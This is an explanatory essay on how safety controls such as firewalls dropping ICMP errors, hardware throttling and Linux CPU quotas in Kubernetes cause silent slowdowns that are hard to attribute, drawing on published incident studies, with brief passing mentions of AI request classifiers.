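# Safety controls that slow systems down without saying so

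## Why a slowdown is harder to trace than a stop

A control is a measure added to a system to prevent harm. Examples include firewalls, limits that keep a processor from overheating, and filters that screen requests to an AI model for signs of misuse. Every control produces some false positives, in which it holds up harmless work by mistake, and its checks take time. The people affected may press for the control's removal, so it matters whether they can tell which of their problems it causes.

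### Four ways for a control to act

The simplest thing a control can do is refuse an action. When a website rejects a login after too many wrong passwords and gives that as the reason, the attempt stops at once and the user can see why.

The alternatives to stopping an action leave it running. A control can delay a request, for instance by holding it for inspection. It can throttle a process, device or connection, keeping it below the speed it could reach. Or it can substitute something weaker for what the user asked for. According to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*, Google's search engine does this under heavy load by favouring higher-ranked pages, which may make the results less accurate. It recomputes the results once the load falls. In AI services, the substitute is often another model. A classifier, a model that labels requests or answers as risky or not, flags the request,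 and the service reroutes it to a fallback model, usually a weaker one, which writes the answer.

A silent slowdown is a loss of speed or quality that a safety control causes without notice to the affected person, and that looks like an ordinary fault.

There are good reasons to slow a client instead of rejecting its requests. In a chapter on resilient systems, Google describes two automatic responses to overload. Load shedding returns errors for the excess requests. Throttling delays each response until closer to the request's deadline, so a client that sends its requests one after another sends fewer of them. This relieves the server without failing any requests. But unlike a client that receives an error, a throttled client can't tell from the late response alone that the server intervened. The chapter recommends recording every level of degradation, whatever triggered it, because engineers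 will need the information for diagnosis.

### Designs that stop on purpose

Computer scientists have long preferred components that stop outright when something goes wrong. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts on any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside it. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, broke the idea into three properties. The processor halts instead of producing a wrong result that others could see. Any other processor can detect that it has halted. The others can also read the part of its storage that survives the failure, which lets them pick up its work.

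Schneider conceded that real processors have none of these properties. Finite hardware can only approximate them, because enough simultaneous failures would also disable the error detection. His approximation tolerates up to k failures by running k + 1 copies of a program on separate processors and keeping 2k + 1 copies of the storage. Whenever the program writes to storage, the storage processes compare the requests from all the copies. If the requests differ, the storage processes signal the copies to halt and set a variable named "failed" to true, which any other processor can read at any time. Much of this machinery exists to make a failure public. A component that slows down silently provides no such record, so nobody else can look up the change in its behaviour.

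Fail-fast is the looser, everyday name for the same preference. A component that goes wrong stops immediately, and the rest of the system reorganises to work without it. In *Fail fast is failing fast*, Helland warns that this approach works less well in cloud computing because servers and networks often slow down instead of stopping, and "running slow is WAY worse than failing-fast."

When the control itself breaks, it can fail open, which lets everything through, or fail closed, which blocks everything. Google's chapter gives the example of an access control list, the list of who may do what, that fails to load. A system built for reliability then defaults to "allow all", and one built for security defaults to "deny all". Google tells each organisation to settle its minimum security posture first and then find ways to keep the critical security functions available. Failing closed is easier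 to diagnose because locked-out users complain within minutes. When a control fails open, users have no reason to complain, and the protection may be gone for a long time before anybody checks. Neither term describes a control that keeps working but slows everything behind it.

### Gray failure

Fail-stop design assumes that a component is either up or down and that everyone can agree which. In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to describe a class of faults that violate this assumption. Colyer explains their model in *Gray failure*. The system contains an observer, typically a failure detector, and a reactor that restarts or replaces whatever the observer reports as broken. The applications that use the system are outside it and get a separate indication of its health from slow responses and errors. A gray failure occurs when at least one application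 finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability, and they attribute most Azure incidents to gray failure.

In one of their examples, a cloud customer rents a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that runs on a physical host. A small program on the host, the host agent, communicates with the virtual machine and sends the failure detector regular signals, called heartbeats, that the machine is running. The virtual machine then develops severe network trouble, and the customer's own users suffer. The agent's calls to the virtual machine never leave the host, so they do not cross the faulty network, and the heartbeats keep arriving on time. The detector registers the machine as healthy, so the reactor does not act. Nothing happens until the customer reports the problem, which is why these incidents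 left long gaps between the first harm and the repair.

Monitoring can miss a slowdown caused by a control just as easily as one caused by a network fault. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that works perfectly for probes inside the data centre while its users have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overwhelmed firewall.

Missing evidence also leads people to blame the wrong component. Azure's virtual machines run in one cluster and access their disks in another over the network. If a storage or network fault cuts a machine off from its disk, the machine may crash. If no detector catches the underlying fault, the computing cluster's detector attributes the crash to the computing side because it occurred there. Teams responsible for different subsystems blamed each other for such incidents without clear evidence. Misattribution also happens with controls,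 when people blame a control for a fault it did not cause or blame something else for the control's effect.

Automatic repair can make the same mistake. In another Azure incident, a bug hid that a storage server was short of capacity, so the storage manager kept sending it requests, and the server repeatedly crashed and rebooted. The failure detector detected the reboots, classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. This shifted the load to the remaining servers, which failed in the same way, causing a cascade.

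Colyer asks whether gray failures are simply a result of poor monitoring. The blogger muratbuffalo (2019), in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, goes further and argues that they come from gaps in the specification, since engineers who had written down what "healthy" means would have built a detector for its absence. Huang and colleagues reply that a cloud provider with many customers cannot track how each of them uses the system, and they propose combining observations from many vantage points. They seem to be right about faults in general, because nobody can specify every way in which a network may misbehave. The objection is much stronger for controls, and the principle muratbuffalo draws from the debate, "don't ever mask a fault silently," suits them well. A control acts on a rule that somebody wrote, at a moment the software can log, so the operator only needs to keep the record and doesn't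 have to detect anything.

### When protection is the cause

The fullest collection of slowdown reports is about hardware. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) gathers 101 reports from 12 institutions about components that kept working far below their expected speed. A longer journal version by Gunawi and colleagues expands the collection to 114 reports from 14 institutions and gives similar results for how long engineers took to pinpoint the cause.

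| Time to pinpoint the cause | Conference version, 101 reports | Journal version, 114 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1% | 1% |
| Hours | 13% | 10% |
| Days | 13% | 11% |
| Weeks | 11% | 18% |
| Months | 17% | 23% |
| Unknown | 45% | 37% |

Among the cases where the time is known, about half in the conference version and about two thirds in the journal version took weeks or months. These shares probably overstate the typical delay, because the reports are anecdotes from engineers who remembered the incidents for their severe damage, and a fault fixed within hours is less likely to be remembered. Gunawi and colleagues say their material cannot show how often hardware slows down. They considered slowdowns rarer than outright failure, but *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes them as common.

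In several of the reports, the hardware was slow because a protective mechanism was working as intended. Processors at a site 7,500 feet up grew hot and entered thermal throttling, the automatic reduction in speed that prevents heat damage. The processors were not faulty, but the vendor's cooling design was inadequate at that altitude. In apparently the same incident, the vendor spent months failing to reproduce the problem in a test facility at sea level. Elsewhere, four machines shared two power supplies, and when one supply failed, the processors on all four dropped to half speed. The operators took days to find the cause because they could not see the health of the power supplies. In a third case, a faulty sensor on a motherboard sent a false reading to the operating system, which responded as designed by running the processors slowly in energy-saving mode.

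Disk controllers are a related example from outside the study by Gunawi and colleagues. Many servers have a controller that can run in write-back mode, reporting a write as complete once the data reaches its fast memory, or cache, and copying it to disk afterwards. This is safe only while a battery can preserve the cache through a power cut. A controller without a reliable battery therefore switches to write-through mode, where it waits for the data to reach the disk before reporting each write as complete.

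In Percona's *On the perils of uniform hardware and RAID auto-learn cycles*, a database consultant recounts an emergency in which some of a customer's servers began taking seconds to run queries that normally finished almost instantly. Neither the traffic nor the code had changed, and some servers recovered while apparently identical ones stayed slow. The consultant asked on a hunch whether the machines came from a single shipment. They did, and the customer had recently rebooted them all together. Their controllers had therefore started a periodic battery test at about the same time, and each had switched to the slower write-through mode during the test. The customer turned off the automatic test and rushed the change out before the slowdown could reach hundreds of other machines.

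That remedy removed a protection. One reader objected in the comments that a battery can die unnoticed without the test, and the consultant recommended replacing the controller's own test cycle with tests scheduled on the server. Another reader posted system logs from his own servers that explicitly recorded the change of mode, but a third replied that the usual Linux drivers for these controllers leave no such entry. The manufacturers do explain the behaviour. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support article revised in October 2025, lists the log messages that identify it. Intel's *Set Proper Cache Options when Doing I/O Performance Test* gives the purpose (avoiding data loss), the setting that turns the protection off, and a warning against running without a battery.

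One institution in the study by Gunawi and colleagues deliberately turned slowdowns into stops. It set a program to monitor the temperature and voltage of each processor and shut the machine down if either came near its limit, reasoning that "a dead node is better than a slow node." But a detector with false positives shuts down healthy machines, and removing machines that are only 10 or 20% slow can put data at risk. Operators also have to decide how slow is too slow, which they don't have to do when a machine stops completely. One contributor to the journal version normally sees responses in 10 to 20 milliseconds but raises an alarm only at 100 to 200 seconds, ten thousand times as long, because operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. Delays too short to trigger the alarm are left for users to notice.

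### The arithmetic of blame

How likely is it, then, that a given slow job is slow because of the control? Suppose that the control touches a share *f* of all jobs and makes a touched job slow with probability *d*, and that other causes slow a share *b* of the jobs it does not touch. The share of all jobs that are both touched and slow is *fd*. The share that are untouched and slow is (1 − *f*)*b*. By Bayes' rule,

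P(control | slow) = *fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

The formula neglects the few touched jobs that the control spares and some other cause slows, which makes almost no difference here.

Suppose a control touches 1% of jobs and slows 90% of those, while other causes slow 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 jobs, the control slows 90 and other causes slow 198, so the control accounts for about 31% of the 288 slow jobs. A user who blames the control for every slow job is wrong more than two times in three, even though it slows nearly everything it touches, and a user who never blames it misses 90 real cases. If the 90% and 2% rates stay the same, the control becomes the likelier explanation for a slow job only when it touches more than about 2.2% of jobs.

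The result depends heavily on how often other causes slow jobs. If they slow one job in a thousand instead of one in fifty, the control's share of the slow jobs rises to about 90%; if they slow one in ten, it falls to about 8%. A user normally knows none of the three numbers, and the operator may know only the first. The same difficulty affects judgements about real AI safeguards, such as Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development requests.

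It also matters whether one counts calls or jobs. Huang and colleagues point out that when a request fans out into *m* separate calls, each passing through one of *n* switches at random, its chance of meeting a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*, which quickly approaches 1 as *m* grows. Similarly, if a control has an independent 1% chance of touching each call, about 63% of jobs that make 100 calls will contain at least one touched call. If one touched call is enough to hold up the whole job with the same 90% probability, the formula gives about 99%. An operator could therefore report accurately that the control affects 1% of calls even when a user is right to blame it for a slow afternoon.

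Recording whether the control touched each job removes most of the guesswork. Ideally the record also includes a reason code, a machine-readable label for which control acted and why. In the first example, the record rules out the control for all 198 slow jobs that it never touched, and nobody has to estimate *f*, *d* or *b*. A small doubt remains for the touched jobs, since about 2% of them would have been slow anyway. A monthly total of interventions is much less useful, because it supplies *f* but a user with a slow job still has only the 31% estimate. The record must also be complete, because otherwise a missing entry doesn't show that the control didn't touch the job.

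Gunawi and colleagues describe a fault that the finer record would reveal. In Hadoop, a system that splits large computations across many machines, two tasks may both fetch data from a machine with a failing network card. Both tasks slow down equally, so when Hadoop compares their overall progress, it finds neither behind and never starts a replacement. If each task reported the progress of its individual transfers, the slow machine would stand out immediately. In one of their experiments, a single degraded card reduced a 30-machine cluster's output from 170 jobs an hour to one.

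A control is legible when the people who must judge it can see what it does, why, and how much it slows the work. The operator's engineers may be able to see this when customers can't, so the per-job record has to reach whoever is assigning blame for the slowdown.

### Choice of cases

Each of the eight cases that follow has a documented control, a documented loss of speed or quality, and a known outcome for the control. Four come from networking, operating systems and phones, and four from AI companies in 2025 and 2026. The control need not have caused the loss, since wrongful blame can damage a control as much as a loss it really causes. Selecting cases this way favours slowdowns that somebody eventually explained. Gunawi and colleagues suspected the same bias in their own collection, and strongly believed that many more incidents had gone unnoticed.

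## Firewalls that discard the error message

Computers send data over the internet in packets, and every link along a route has a maximum packet size. An ordinary Ethernet link carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes. A tunnel carries smaller ones because it wraps each packet inside another, which takes up room. If a firewall blocks the error message that reports an oversized packet, connections can open normally and then hang, and users have little reason to suspect the firewall.

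### How a sender finds the right size

Large packets are efficient because much of the work of moving data is repeated for each packet. A router can cut an oversized packet into fragments, but this strains routers and slows connections. *Path MTU Discovery* (Mogul and Deering, 1990), the internet standard RFC 1191, describes a way to avoid fragmentation. MTU stands for maximum transmission unit, the largest packet that a link can carry.

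The sender starts with the largest packet its own link allows and sets a "don't fragment" flag on everything it sends. If a flagged packet is too large for a router's next link, the router immediately discards it and returns a "fragmentation needed" message giving the reason. The message is sent over ICMP, the Internet Control Message Protocol, which carries the network's error reports. Mogul and Deering added a field to the message for the size that the next link can carry, so the sender knows exactly how far to shrink its packets before it resends the data.

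### Why administrators blocked ICMP

Within three years, router vendors had added a switch that turned ICMP messages off, because some older machines running BSD, a version of Unix, would drop all their connections to a host after any ICMP error on one of them. Knowles (1993), in *IESG Advice from Experience with Path MTU Discovery*, warned that the switch made discovery fail in a "silent, hard to diagnose way" and advised vendors to exempt the "fragmentation needed" message. The exemption would not have hurt the old machines, because they never set the flag that triggers that message.

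Attacks later gave administrators a stronger motive to block ICMP. *Over-Zealous Security Administrators Are Breaking the Internet* (Van den Berg and Dibowitz, 2002) traces the habit to two attacks. The "ping of death" of 1996 crashed many machines with a malformed ping, the ICMP message that tests whether a computer is reachable. The "smurf" attack of 1998 used pings to flood whole networks. ICMP offers users no service of its own, so blocking all of it looked like a harmless precaution. Check Point, then the leading firewall vendor, had allowed ICMP by default. After public criticism over smurf, it changed the default to block everything, and anyone who then installed the product with its default settings broke path MTU discovery.

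An attacker can also forge the "fragmentation needed" message. Mogul and Deering warned that a false one could make a sender shrink its packets to the minimum of 68 bytes, with only 8 bytes of data in each. It is therefore a slight overstatement that letting the message through poses no security risk, a view for which Van den Berg and Dibowitz cite several authorities. But a sender can defend itself by ignoring absurdly small sizes, without a firewall having to block genuine messages.

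### A connection that opens and then hangs

Suppose a laptop and a web server each have an Ethernet link that carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes, but the route between them crosses a tunnel with a limit of 1,400 bytes. A firewall in front of the server lets pings through but discards incoming ICMP error messages.

The two machines open a connection using TCP, a protocol that splits data into segments and resends any that the other side doesn't acknowledge. Each machine announces the largest segment it can receive, which is 1,500 bytes minus 40 for headers, or 1,460. These opening packets are tiny and the laptop's request for a page is only a few hundred bytes, so they all pass through the tunnel. The server then answers with a 1,500-byte packet. The router at the tunnel discards it and returns an error giving the limit of 1,400 bytes, but the firewall discards the error. The server receives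 neither an acknowledgement nor the error, so it resends the packet at the same size. If the error had arrived, the server would have switched to 1,360-byte segments, and the user would probably have noticed nothing.

Engineers call this a black hole. *TCP Problems with Path MTU Discovery* (Lahey, 2000, RFC 2923) includes a recording of one. The sender transmitted the same 1,460 bytes thirteen times, at intervals that grew from about one second to 65 seconds, and stopped after nine minutes. Lahey notes that such connections often end after 15 minutes with no data transferred.

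The usual tests can be misleading because a ping is small by default and gets through. A file-transfer program can log in and exchange commands, then hang when it starts to transfer the file. A full-size ping reveals the fault only if its "don't fragment" flag is set, because otherwise the router may split it into smaller packets that get through. In *Inferring and Debugging Path MTU Discovery Failures*, Luckie, Cho and Owens (2005) suspected that routine monitoring misses these failures for the same reason, which would make them a form of gray failure.

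In the slides for their talk, van den Berg and Dibowitz quote users trying to make sense of the symptoms. One user could open some websites, but others timed out. Another could fetch a page from the router at a remote office but not from the computers behind it. The router probably announced a segment size small enough for its own link, while the computers announced the larger Ethernet size. This makes the computers appear to be at fault rather than the network.

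A user who can reach every other site may blame the one that hangs. That site's staff, who see it working for everyone without a tunnel, may blame the user's internet provider. If one program works and another doesn't, people may suspect the application that fails. *Ending the "silent drop"* (Uko, Griggs and Murray, 2026), a post by the network company Cloudflare about its own product, describes support tickets in which chat works but large uploads and video calls hang. In *IPv6 ICMP "packet too big" filtering considered harmful*, an operator recounts spending days on hanging connections of this kind.

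### How common the fault was

Medina, Allman and Floyd published the first large measurement in *Measuring Interactions Between Transport Protocols and Middleboxes* (2004). Between February and May 2004, they connected to 81,776 web servers, pretended that the route could carry packets of only 256 bytes, and sent each server the matching error message. Discovery worked for 41% of the servers. Another 30% appeared not to attempt it, and 17% kept sending packets that were too big, presumably because something had blocked the message.

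In *Measuring Path MTU Discovery Behaviour*, Luckie and Stasiewicz (2010) repeated the test on 50,000 popular websites with several packet limits. About 6% failed at 1,480 bytes, the size that a common kind of tunnel carries, and about 9% failed at 1,280 bytes. These figures are a better guide to what a tunnel user would have met in 2010 than the 18% that failed at 256 bytes, which would suggest no progress since 2004. A 256-byte limit is unrealistic, and about half of the failures at that size came from software that would not reduce packets below 552 bytes but still left the "don't fragment" flag set.

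Firewalls probably caused many of the remaining failures. Of the servers that handled the error correctly, 85% answered a ping, compared with only 33% of those that failed, which suggests that something was blocking ICMP in general. The most popular sites failed more often than the rest. But Luckie and Stasiewicz estimated that fixing a few apparent software bugs could cut failures by 63%.

Other studies also found failures that firewalls did not cause. In 2005, Luckie, Cho and Owens tested routes to about 135 reachable machines from research networks that carry packets of 9,000 bytes. Path MTU discovery failed for 30% of the machines, but fewer than half of the failures came from a decision to disable ICMP. In several of the others, neighbouring devices had different packet size limits for the link between them.

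Cloudflare later caused a black hole without a firewall by changing how its routers spread traffic across its servers, according to its *Path MTU discovery in practice* (2015). The routers chose a server for each connection from the addresses and port numbers in its packets. An ICMP error comes from a router along the route and lacks those port numbers, so it could reach the wrong server. Some customers who used tunnels lost access entirely. Engineers who looked for a firewall discarding the errors, the usual cause, would also have misattributed the failure.

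### Repairs that leave the firewall alone

The direct fix is a firewall rule that lets the message through. This matters even more in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, because IPv6 routers never fragment packets. *Recommendations for Filtering ICMPv6 Messages in Firewalls* (RFC 4890; Davies and Mohacsi, 2007) sorts ICMP messages by how a firewall should treat them. The categories, as listed in TaoSecurity's *RFC 4890* (2007), range from traffic that "must not be dropped" to traffic that administrators should drop unless there is a good case for allowing it. "Packet too big", the IPv6 version of the message, is in the first category.

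The people who suffer from a black hole rarely control the firewall that causes it. Van den Berg and Dibowitz observed that most remedies changed the users' side, although the mistake was on the server's. They started a public list of affected sites and wrote to the administrators. Inexperience can't have been the whole explanation, because the faulty sites included those of CERT, a centre for coordinating responses to security incidents, and the security company VeriSign.

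One popular workaround is clamping. In the example above, a gateway at the tunnel would rewrite the announced segment size from 1,460 to 1,360 as the opening packets passed, so neither side would send a packet larger than 1,400 bytes. This helps only TCP connections, and only if no other link on the route has a smaller packet limit. Van den Berg and Dibowitz called clamping "particularly nasty" because a router should not alter settings that the two ends have agreed on. By 2010, about 11% of the servers that Luckie and Stasiewicz tested announced a segment size of 1,380, which they associate with clamping devices. Those servers failed at discovery four times as often as the others. Luckie and Stasiewicz suspected that the devices had a bug, which clamping would hide from most users.

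A sender can also treat several timeouts as a sign of a black hole and try smaller packets, often with 536 bytes of data each. This keeps the connection working, but it replaces a hang, which users report, with a slowdown they are less likely to report. A one-megabyte page then takes 1,866 packets instead of the 736 needed at the largest size the tunnel allows. In the 2010 tests, about 2% of servers appear to have waited at least 20 seconds before shrinking their packets.

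Lahey recommended this kind of detection but warned that if senders recovered by themselves, black holes might go "unnoticed and unfixed," and the delays could add up to a "hidden degradation of performance." He suggested that senders log every black hole they detect so that somebody could repair it.

A better method works without the error message. In *Packetization Layer Path MTU Discovery* (RFC 4821), Mathis and Heffner (2007) have the sender start with small packets and probe with larger ones. If a probe arrives, the sender adopts its size. If only the probe is lost, the sender treats it as too big and does not slow down as it would for congestion. Linux included the method but left it off by default. RFC 8899 extended probing to protocols other than TCP, and Cloudflare built it into the program that connects employees' devices to its network. Uko and colleagues announced this in March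 2026, more than 35 years after RFC 1191. In the blog post *Dynamic Path MTU Discovery in Cloudflare One Client* (2026), a network engineer responded to the news with "what took them so long" and wondered whether other vendors had been doing the same for ages.

Probing, clamping and guessing all leave the firewall's rule in place. The rule has lasted mainly because it causes problems for people other than the firewall's operators, so its survival is not evidence that it prevents much harm. The rule has also made engineers reluctant to rely on error messages at all. Medina and colleagues concluded that their results offered little hope to anyone designing new ICMP messages to tell senders about conditions on a route.

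### Dropping or rejecting

Administrators can set a firewall to refuse connections by rejecting them with an error or by dropping them without a reply. In *Linux Firewalls, Third Edition*, Suehring and Ziegler (2005) call silent dropping "almost always the better choice."

A firewall that drops connection attempts without replying can slow down legitimate work. Gillett (2003), in the mailing-list post *RE: Iptables Clues and Advices*, described users who collected mail from an outside server. Many such servers first tried to connect back to the user's network to identify who was connecting. If Gillett's firewall dropped that attempt, the server waited for it to time out, then tried and waited twice more before delivering the mail. When he rejected the attempts instead, each one failed immediately and the download began much sooner.

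SANS Internet Storm Center's *Silent Drop vs Reject Firewall rules* gives two reasons for a firewall to discard packets without sending an error message. An attacker can forge the sender's address on packets so that the firewall's error messages go to a victim, and enough of these messages can help flood the victim. Error messages also help an attacker map which ports (the numbered entry points to a machine's services) the firewall blocks.

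The mapping argument is weak for TCP. An open port has to answer or nobody could use it, so a scanner can count every silent port as blocked. Scanners also set their own time limits, so dropping delays them less than ordinary programs, which may wait for minutes. The argument is better for UDP, a simpler protocol in which even an open port may stay silent, because a scanner can't tell from silence alone whether a port is open or blocked. The argument about forged addresses is stronger, although a firewall could limit how many errors it sends per second.

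Swa Frantzen, a colleague of the diary's author, proposes dropping traffic from the "bad" side and sending rejections to the "good" side. Frantzen also lets network administrators run diagnostic tools through the firewall, so that they don't blame it when it is working as intended. Treating the two sides differently is a sensible compromise where the firewall can tell trusted users from strangers, but a public website's firewall usually can't.

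Neither argument for silence justifies discarding "fragmentation needed" messages. These messages travel towards the protected server, so letting them in reveals nothing about the firewall to an outside scanner and sends no flood to a third party. The firewall has to let them through rather than reject them openly, because internet standards forbid sending an ICMP error in response to another ICMP error.

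## Processor limits in container clusters

An operating system can silently slow a program down by pausing it when it uses too much processor time. Companies with many programs usually package each in a container, together with the files it needs, and use an orchestrator such as Kubernetes to spread the containers over a cluster of machines. Several containers share each machine, so a program stuck in a loop could leave the others with too little processor time. To prevent this, engineers cap the processor time that each container may use.

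### Why clusters have limits

Kubernetes lets engineers set a processor request and a processor limit for each container. The request is the processor time guaranteed to the container even when the machine is busy, and the limit is the most it can use, even when the rest of the machine is idle.

*The container throttling problem*, a 2019 internal Twitter document by Mackey and Luu, describes the main purpose of processor limits as keeping one service's runaway use from affecting the others. Twitter also wanted predictable performance. Without limits, a service on a nearly empty machine could use every core, and its owners found its performance hard to reason about.

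Buffer's *Kubernetes* (2020) reports that on some of the company's machines, containers without limits used so much processor time that the kubelet, the program that manages a machine's containers, stopped responding. Kubernetes moved the containers to other machines, where the same thing happened.

A processor limit is much less visible in its effects than a memory limit. When a container exceeds its memory limit, the system kills it, and Kubernetes records the reason as "OOMKilled" (out of memory). A container that reaches its processor limit keeps running but responds late. Jakobs (2019), in *Ensuring Kubernetes Cost Efficiency across (many) Clusters*, slides about the retailer Zalando, explains that the system can take processor time away quickly and "only" cause slowness.

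### Forty milliseconds in every hundred

Linux enforces the limit through bandwidth control in its Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS), which divides processor time among programs. According to the kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*, each container gets a quota of processor time for each period, which lasts 100 milliseconds by default. Once the container has used its quota, the kernel throttles it until the next period begins.

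*Unthrottled*, an account by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, gives the example of a single-threaded program limited to 0.4 of a core, which allows 40 ms of work per 100 ms period. The program receives a request that needs 200 ms of processor time. In each of the first four periods, it works for 40 ms and waits for 60 ms. It does the last 40 ms of work at the start of the fifth period and answers after 440 ms. Without the limit, it would have answered after 200 ms.

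If one such request arrives each second, the program uses 200 ms of processor time per second. The usual graph of average use shows 20% of a core, only half the limit, so there seems to be no problem. But the kernel's counters show that the program had work to do in five periods (nr_periods) and ran out of quota in four of them (nr_throttled), so the kernel throttled it in 80% of its active periods. These counters cover the whole container, so they can't show whether the limit delayed a particular request, and a customer waiting for a web page never sees them.

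Programs with many threads use up their quota faster. In an example from Learnk8s' *CPU limits and aggressive throttling in Kubernetes*, a container with a limit of two cores can use 200 ms of CPU time in each 100 ms period. Ten threads running at once use it up in 20 ms, and all of them then stop for 80 ms. Uber's *Avoiding CPU Throttling in a Containerized Environment* reports that requests that usually took a few milliseconds could take more than 100 ms.

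Twitter's largest service had a quota of 20 cores but began to fail its load test at an average use of about eight cores, because brief spikes above 20 were exhausting the quota. After engineers reduced the number of threads, the service could handle about twice the load. Mackey and Luu also describe a "throttling death spiral", in which requests keep arriving while a container is paused, so it resumes with more work and uses up its next quota sooner. A small increase in load can therefore cause a healthy service to fail.

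### A fix that caused more throttling

All of this can happen when the limit works as designed, but from 2018 the kernel also throttled many programs that had used much less than their quota.

Shortly after the release of Linux 4.18, Indeed's engineers noticed that their web applications' slowest responses were getting slower, although processor use looked normal. Dave Chiluk, a Linux engineer at the company, later gave a talk on the investigation. His slides, *Throttling*, list the possible causes the team considered: the number of cores, the processor architecture, the kernel version, and the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors. It was reasonable to suspect the patches, which also slow systems down, but they were not the cause.

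One engineer saw that nr_throttled was very high for the slow applications, and the team began dividing it by nr_periods to find others. When they raised the limit for one application, its response time fell from more than 200 ms to 13 ms. This suggested that the limit was causing the delays, but it did not explain how a program could run out of quota that it had barely used.

Ordinary load tests did not reliably reproduce the fault, so the team wrote a test program that combined busy threads with threads that did a little work and then slept, as a web application's worker threads do. They ran it on successive kernel versions and traced the throttling to a single change in *sched/fair* (Pang 2018). Xunlei Pang, an engineer at Alibaba, had made the change to stop needless throttling of containers with low processor use.

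The second part of Indeed's *Unthrottled* explains what went wrong. The kernel keeps each container's quota in a central pool and hands it out to individual cores in slices of 5 ms. When the container's threads on a core go idle, the kernel returns all but 1 ms of the unused time to the pool. It leaves that millisecond so the cores compete less for access to the pool. The leftover time was supposed to expire at the end of the period, but because of a bug introduced in 2014, it almost never did on Indeed's machines. Pang's correction made it expire.

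A container with threads spread across an 88-core machine could now lose 1 ms on each of 87 cores in every period, or 0.87 of a core in total. That would leave a container limited to one core with about an eighth of its allowance. Red Hat's *CFS quotas can lead to unnecessary throttling in OpenShift Container Platform* reports a similar figure for some Java applications, which were allowed one core but never used more than 0.1 while the kernel continually throttled them.

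Larger machines made the loss worse. Chiluk (2019) reported in a message to the kernel developers, *Cgroup cpu throttling with low cpu usage of multi-threaded applications*, that performance had fallen when Indeed moved from 46-core to 80-core machines. An engineer could easily have blamed the new hardware. At a conference, Chiluk and engineers from Netflix and Yelp discovered that all three companies had run into the problem separately.

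### Loosening the limit

Indeed's engineers first tried carrying unused quota over into the next period, but then all the cores competed for the central pool as each period began. Returning every unused millisecond immediately also caused too much competition. They settled on deleting the expiry rule, which took five months of debate and six versions of the patch.

The main worry was that a container could now exceed its quota in some periods. Chiluk (2019) replied in *cgroup* that expiry had already been broken for years, and he had argued in his first message that nobody had complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because the 2014 bug had let containers exceed the limit only slightly, and the occasional loss of a millisecond by a neighbouring container would have been hard to notice. A better argument is that the excess is small, typically at most 1 ms per core, and comes from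 time the container received earlier and did not use, so the limit still holds on average over longer intervals.

The kernel developers accepted the change in August 2019. Chiluk (2019) reports in *sched/fair* that it made an artificial test program almost 30 times faster on an 80-core machine with a quota of 10 ms. A more useful result is that the worst response time in one of Indeed's own applications fell from over two seconds to 30 ms. The fix became part of Linux 5.4, and several distributors added it to older versions.

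### Removing limits altogether

By March 2019, Zalando had decided to turn off processor quotas in all its clusters rather than wait for the fix. Jakobs shows a test in which a program with a quota of 20 ms per period repeatedly did 5 ms of work and then slept for half a second. The program should never have used up its quota, yet five of the ten rounds took between 94 and 99 ms.

Buffer removed the limits from every service that its users depended on, directly or indirectly, and its main landing page became up to 22 times faster. But the company was still running a kernel without the fix, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the bug and how much from avoiding normal throttling. Buffer later changed its advice, recommending that readers upgrade the kernel before considering removing limits.

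As a precaution, it also put the services without limits on separate machines and set each request more than 20% above the highest use it had seen in several months. This meant fewer containers per machine and more idle capacity when traffic was low.

AWS's *Using Prometheus to Avoid Disasters with Kubernetes CPU Limits* describes a team that found it hard to believe its CPU limits were causing an outage, because it had used the same limits for over two years. A chart of throttling confirmed that the limits were the cause. Indeed's experience shows that a new kernel or a larger machine can change the effect of an unchanged limit, so a long record without trouble is weak evidence that a limit is harmless.

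The software company Robusta's *For the love of god, stop using CPU limits on Kubernetes (updated)* recommends setting accurate requests for every container and not setting processor limits. It notes that Tim Hockin, one of the original Kubernetes maintainers, has given the same advice for years.

Shetty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *CPU-Limits kill Performance*, tested whether processor limits should still be removed after the kernel fix. In a hotel-booking application with 19 containers, a limit on one container made the slowest responses five times slower. When they removed the limits, the application needed 38% less processor capacity on average to meet the same response-time target. Both results come from a benchmark, so savings elsewhere may differ.

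Critics of processor limits also dispute that they are necessary for safety. Kubernetes does not place containers on a machine if their total requests exceed its capacity, and when the machine is full, its scheduler still gives each container the processor time it requested. In one experiment, two applications shared a four-core machine, and one grew far beyond its request. Its responses slowed down, but the other application's did not. Uber calls running without isolation "a very bad idea" because one process can starve the rest of processor time. Accurate requests address most of that objection if the operator also reserves time for system programs such as the kubelet.

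CPU requests don't stop a program from slowing its neighbours by filling the processor's cache or using up memory bandwidth. Shetty and colleagues accept limits on background jobs for this reason.

In a defence of limits on the Kubernetes blog (2023), an engineer at Grafana Labs takes the opposite view of batch jobs, arguing that limits make less sense for them because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. That is a good reason not to worry about the job's own speed, but it doesn't help the other programs on the machine.

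The blog post is more persuasive about predictability. A container without a limit may run well for months on capacity that other containers on the machine aren't using. A shop that plans for Black Friday from those measurements may find the spare capacity gone because Kubernetes has placed more containers there. The engineer adds that it is hard to determine afterwards how much capacity a container had at a given moment. Twitter had already run its services without quotas, and most service owners found it too difficult to estimate performance under load. Mackey and Luu also mention a company that removed quotas to stop throttling and then had severe incidents when load was high.

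Removing a limit can thus replace one silent slowdown with another. If a service is slow because other containers on the machine are busy, nr_throttled stays at zero, so engineers can't rely on the counter that helped Indeed find its problem. For services that must respond quickly, the evidence still favours removing limits, as long as somebody keeps the CPU requests accurate and monitors how busy each machine is.

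### Burst allowances and current advice

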